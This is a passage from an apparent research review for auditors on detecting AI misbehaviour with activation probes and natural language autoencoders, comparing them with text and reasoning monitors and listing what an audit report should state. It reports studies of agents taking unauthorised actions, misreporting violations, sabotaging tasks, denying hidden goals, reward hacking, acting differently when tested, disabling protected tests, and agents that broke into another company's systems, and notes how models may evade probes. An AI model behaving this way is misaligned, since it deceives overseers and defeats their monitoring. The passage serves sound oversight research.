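| Just before the command | AUROC 0.941, about level with the text classifier (+0.007) and slightly behind the reasoning monitor (−0.022) |

The probe predicted the violation better than reading the agent's text only when neither method predicted it well. By the time the probe reached 0.941, the agent had written out its plan, and reading the plan worked as well or slightly better. The agent had the decisive fact in its context, but the probe cannot show that it "knew", as the paper's title puts it, because the environment's label records only what the agent did.

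Probes helped more when the agents were told to hide something. Fayyazi and colleagues also tried to predict whether an agent would later misreport a violation. When they told agents to keep any mention of permissions out of their reasoning, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the reasoning monitor. Without that instruction, a text classifier did better than the probes, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.67.

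Hollinsworth and colleagues' results on sabotage look more favourable to probes, partly because their text monitors could not read the agent's reasoning. Their best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of tasks, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. The difference was much larger at a 1% false positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, one of the nonlinear probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than the strongest text monitor. However, they set each threshold on harmless steps from the same test episodes, so the 1% rate is exact for those episodes but may not hold in a new environment.

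The headline figures for these applications are hard to compare because each false alarm rate has a different denominator:

| Target | Source of the labels | AUROC | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims by agents (Zhang and colleagues) | Judge model with execution record | 0.979 | 18.9% | 1% of neutral turns |
| Deception in role-play (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 0.964 | 73.2%, corrected | 1% of neutral replies |
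| Denials of a hidden goal (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Training record and judge model | 0.995 | 94% | 3% of honest denials |
| Unauthorised actions (Fayyazi and colleagues) | Environment | 0.941 | 84–98% | 7–14% of permitted steps |

An auditor looking for a method to copy could reasonably start with the one in the last row. It has the lowest AUROC and the highest false alarm rate, but also the hardest negatives and the most reliable labels.

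### Reward hacking and evaluation awareness

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite Goodfire's *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations During LLM Evaluations* (2026) among the studies in which probes detected this behaviour. An auditor can label examples for such a probe fairly objectively by running each program on inputs that the model never saw. A program may also fail on these inputs because of an ordinary bug, so the training data should include such failures as hard negatives.

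Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model could use this to lie in easily detectable ways during a test and more subtly in ordinary use. The catch rate measured in the test would then be higher than the catch rate in ordinary use, and no choice of threshold could correct the error. They knew of no study that had tested whether this happens with lie detectors, although other researchers had seen frontier models behave strategically in evaluations.

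An auditor might train a probe for evaluation awareness, using test prompts as positives and real users' requests as negatives. These labels record where a prompt came from, which may differ from what the model takes it to be. A model can mistake an odd request from a real user for a test, or fail to recognise a realistic test. Test prompts also tend to be tidier than real ones, and the probe may be detecting that difference, so the auditor needs to compare it with a classifier that reads only the text. A model trained against a probe may also learn to evade it.

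### Readers that need no chosen target

Every probe so far detects only what the auditor chose in advance to look for. An auditor who trains a probe to detect lies about permissions will not learn from it that the model is also steering customers towards one supplier. Natural language autoencoders instead produce a written description of an activation, without any labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and applied it to audits.

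The method uses two language models. The first, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to reproduce the activation. Reinforcement learning trains both models together and rewards them when the reconstruction is close to the original. A description has to preserve a lot of information about the activation to earn a high reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training.

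A sentence is much easier for someone new to a model to use than a list of numbers. It can mention a goal that nobody thought to look for, and may suggest which cases to collect for further tests. Sparse autoencoders also need no chosen target, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes their output as still complex.

The reward doesn't directly measure whether a description is true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the model is planning to deceive the user" whenever a conversation involves a negotiation. If the reconstructor has learned that this phrase stands for negotiations, it can still produce a good reconstruction, and both models receive a high reward. An auditor who read the phrase literally would raise a false alarm. Cooney and colleagues have a related concern about activation oracles. They think such tools could in principle provide evidence of beliefs, but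 that reliable and general evidence is hard to get in practice.

An auditor can measure a description's false positive rate only after turning the description into a yes-or-no claim. For example, if it mentions a hidden preference for one cloud provider, the auditor can count how often the same claim appears for models known to lack that preference. The auditor can also treat the description as a hypothesis, collect new labelled cases and train a linear probe on them. The test set should exclude the cases that suggested the hypothesis, because the auditor already knows they fit it.

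### What access an auditor needs

All of these methods need activations, which companies are often reluctant to share. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much activations help. For each of four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, they trained small neural networks to classify whether a reply was a lie. The lies in the training data were wrong answers that models gave when instructed to deceive, about facts they otherwise got right.

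The lowest level of access included only the question and the reply. The next level added eight numbers summarising the probabilities of the reply's tokens. Further levels added activations, starting with the layer nearest the output. The table shows average AUROCs. The value for 100 transcripts without activations is calculated from the gain that Goyal and colleagues report.

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
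|---|---|---|
| No activations | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

100 transcripts with activations from one layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 transcripts without activations. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, and a classifier 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An auditor negotiating with a company should therefore ask for one layer first.

An auditor's request for activations can be quite small. Goyal and colleagues averaged the activations over the tokens of each reply and compressed the result to 256 numbers. At that size, the company would hand over only 25,600 numbers for 100 transcripts. However, averaging would prevent the auditor from seeing where in a reply the signal appears, which some questions about timing require.

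The value of access varied between models. From the text alone, the classifier scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Its score on Mistral also kept improving with access to deeper layers. The comparison may overstate what activations add, because it reduces the output probabilities to eight summary numbers, which leave out much of the information. Goyal and colleagues also note that the classifiers may have partly detected the instruction to lie.

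Their results on new kinds of lies support that suspicion. With the most data and full access, the classifiers' average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on types they had not seen. In one of the new types, a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the question comes with a harmful purpose. Llama's AUROC there was 0.49, no better than guessing, and more access made the results slightly worse.

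Bad labels may explain part of that failure. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the labels on this setting's Llama transcripts, and its judgments differed from the labels on 34% of the replies marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. If all of those differing labels were wrong and the errors were random, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.77. That is still far above 0.49, so the classifiers must also have transferred poorly.

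To audit a model with probes, an auditor needs saved activations and the exact text the model read, including the system prompt and any private reasoning. The auditor also needs the execution log as a reference and must be able to run new cases through the model to build hard negatives. Steering requires permission to change activations as well as read them. Actual investigations can have far less access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, so they could not have run matched cases through it.

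### What the audit report should state

Goyal and colleagues cite a proposal for "audit cards", which would standardise how evaluators describe their work, including the access they had. For a probe, such a card needs several further entries:

| Entry | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target | The decision in plain words, the model version, the layer and token position, and the kinds of cases covered |
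| Labels | Who or what supplied them, which cases the auditor excluded, and the independent reference |
| Baselines | Results on the same cases from the model's answer, its output scores, the text and any readable reasoning |
| Threshold | The neutral data, the false alarm rate and its unit (token, turn, reply or run), and whether the auditor fixed it before testing |
| Error counts | False alarms and missed decisions as counts with intervals, separately for neutral cases and hard negatives, and how many unflagged cases someone checked |
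| Causal tests | The intervention, its control and the size of the effect, or a statement that nobody ran one |
| Access | What the auditor could read, run and change, and what the company withheld |

The example of the coding agent that disables protected tests shows why the baseline entry belongs next to the error counts. Asking the agent worked better than using the probe, since the agent's answers caught 80 of the 100 cases with 45 false alarms, while the probe caught 73 with roughly 83 false alarms. Without the baseline, the probe's results would look moderately useful.
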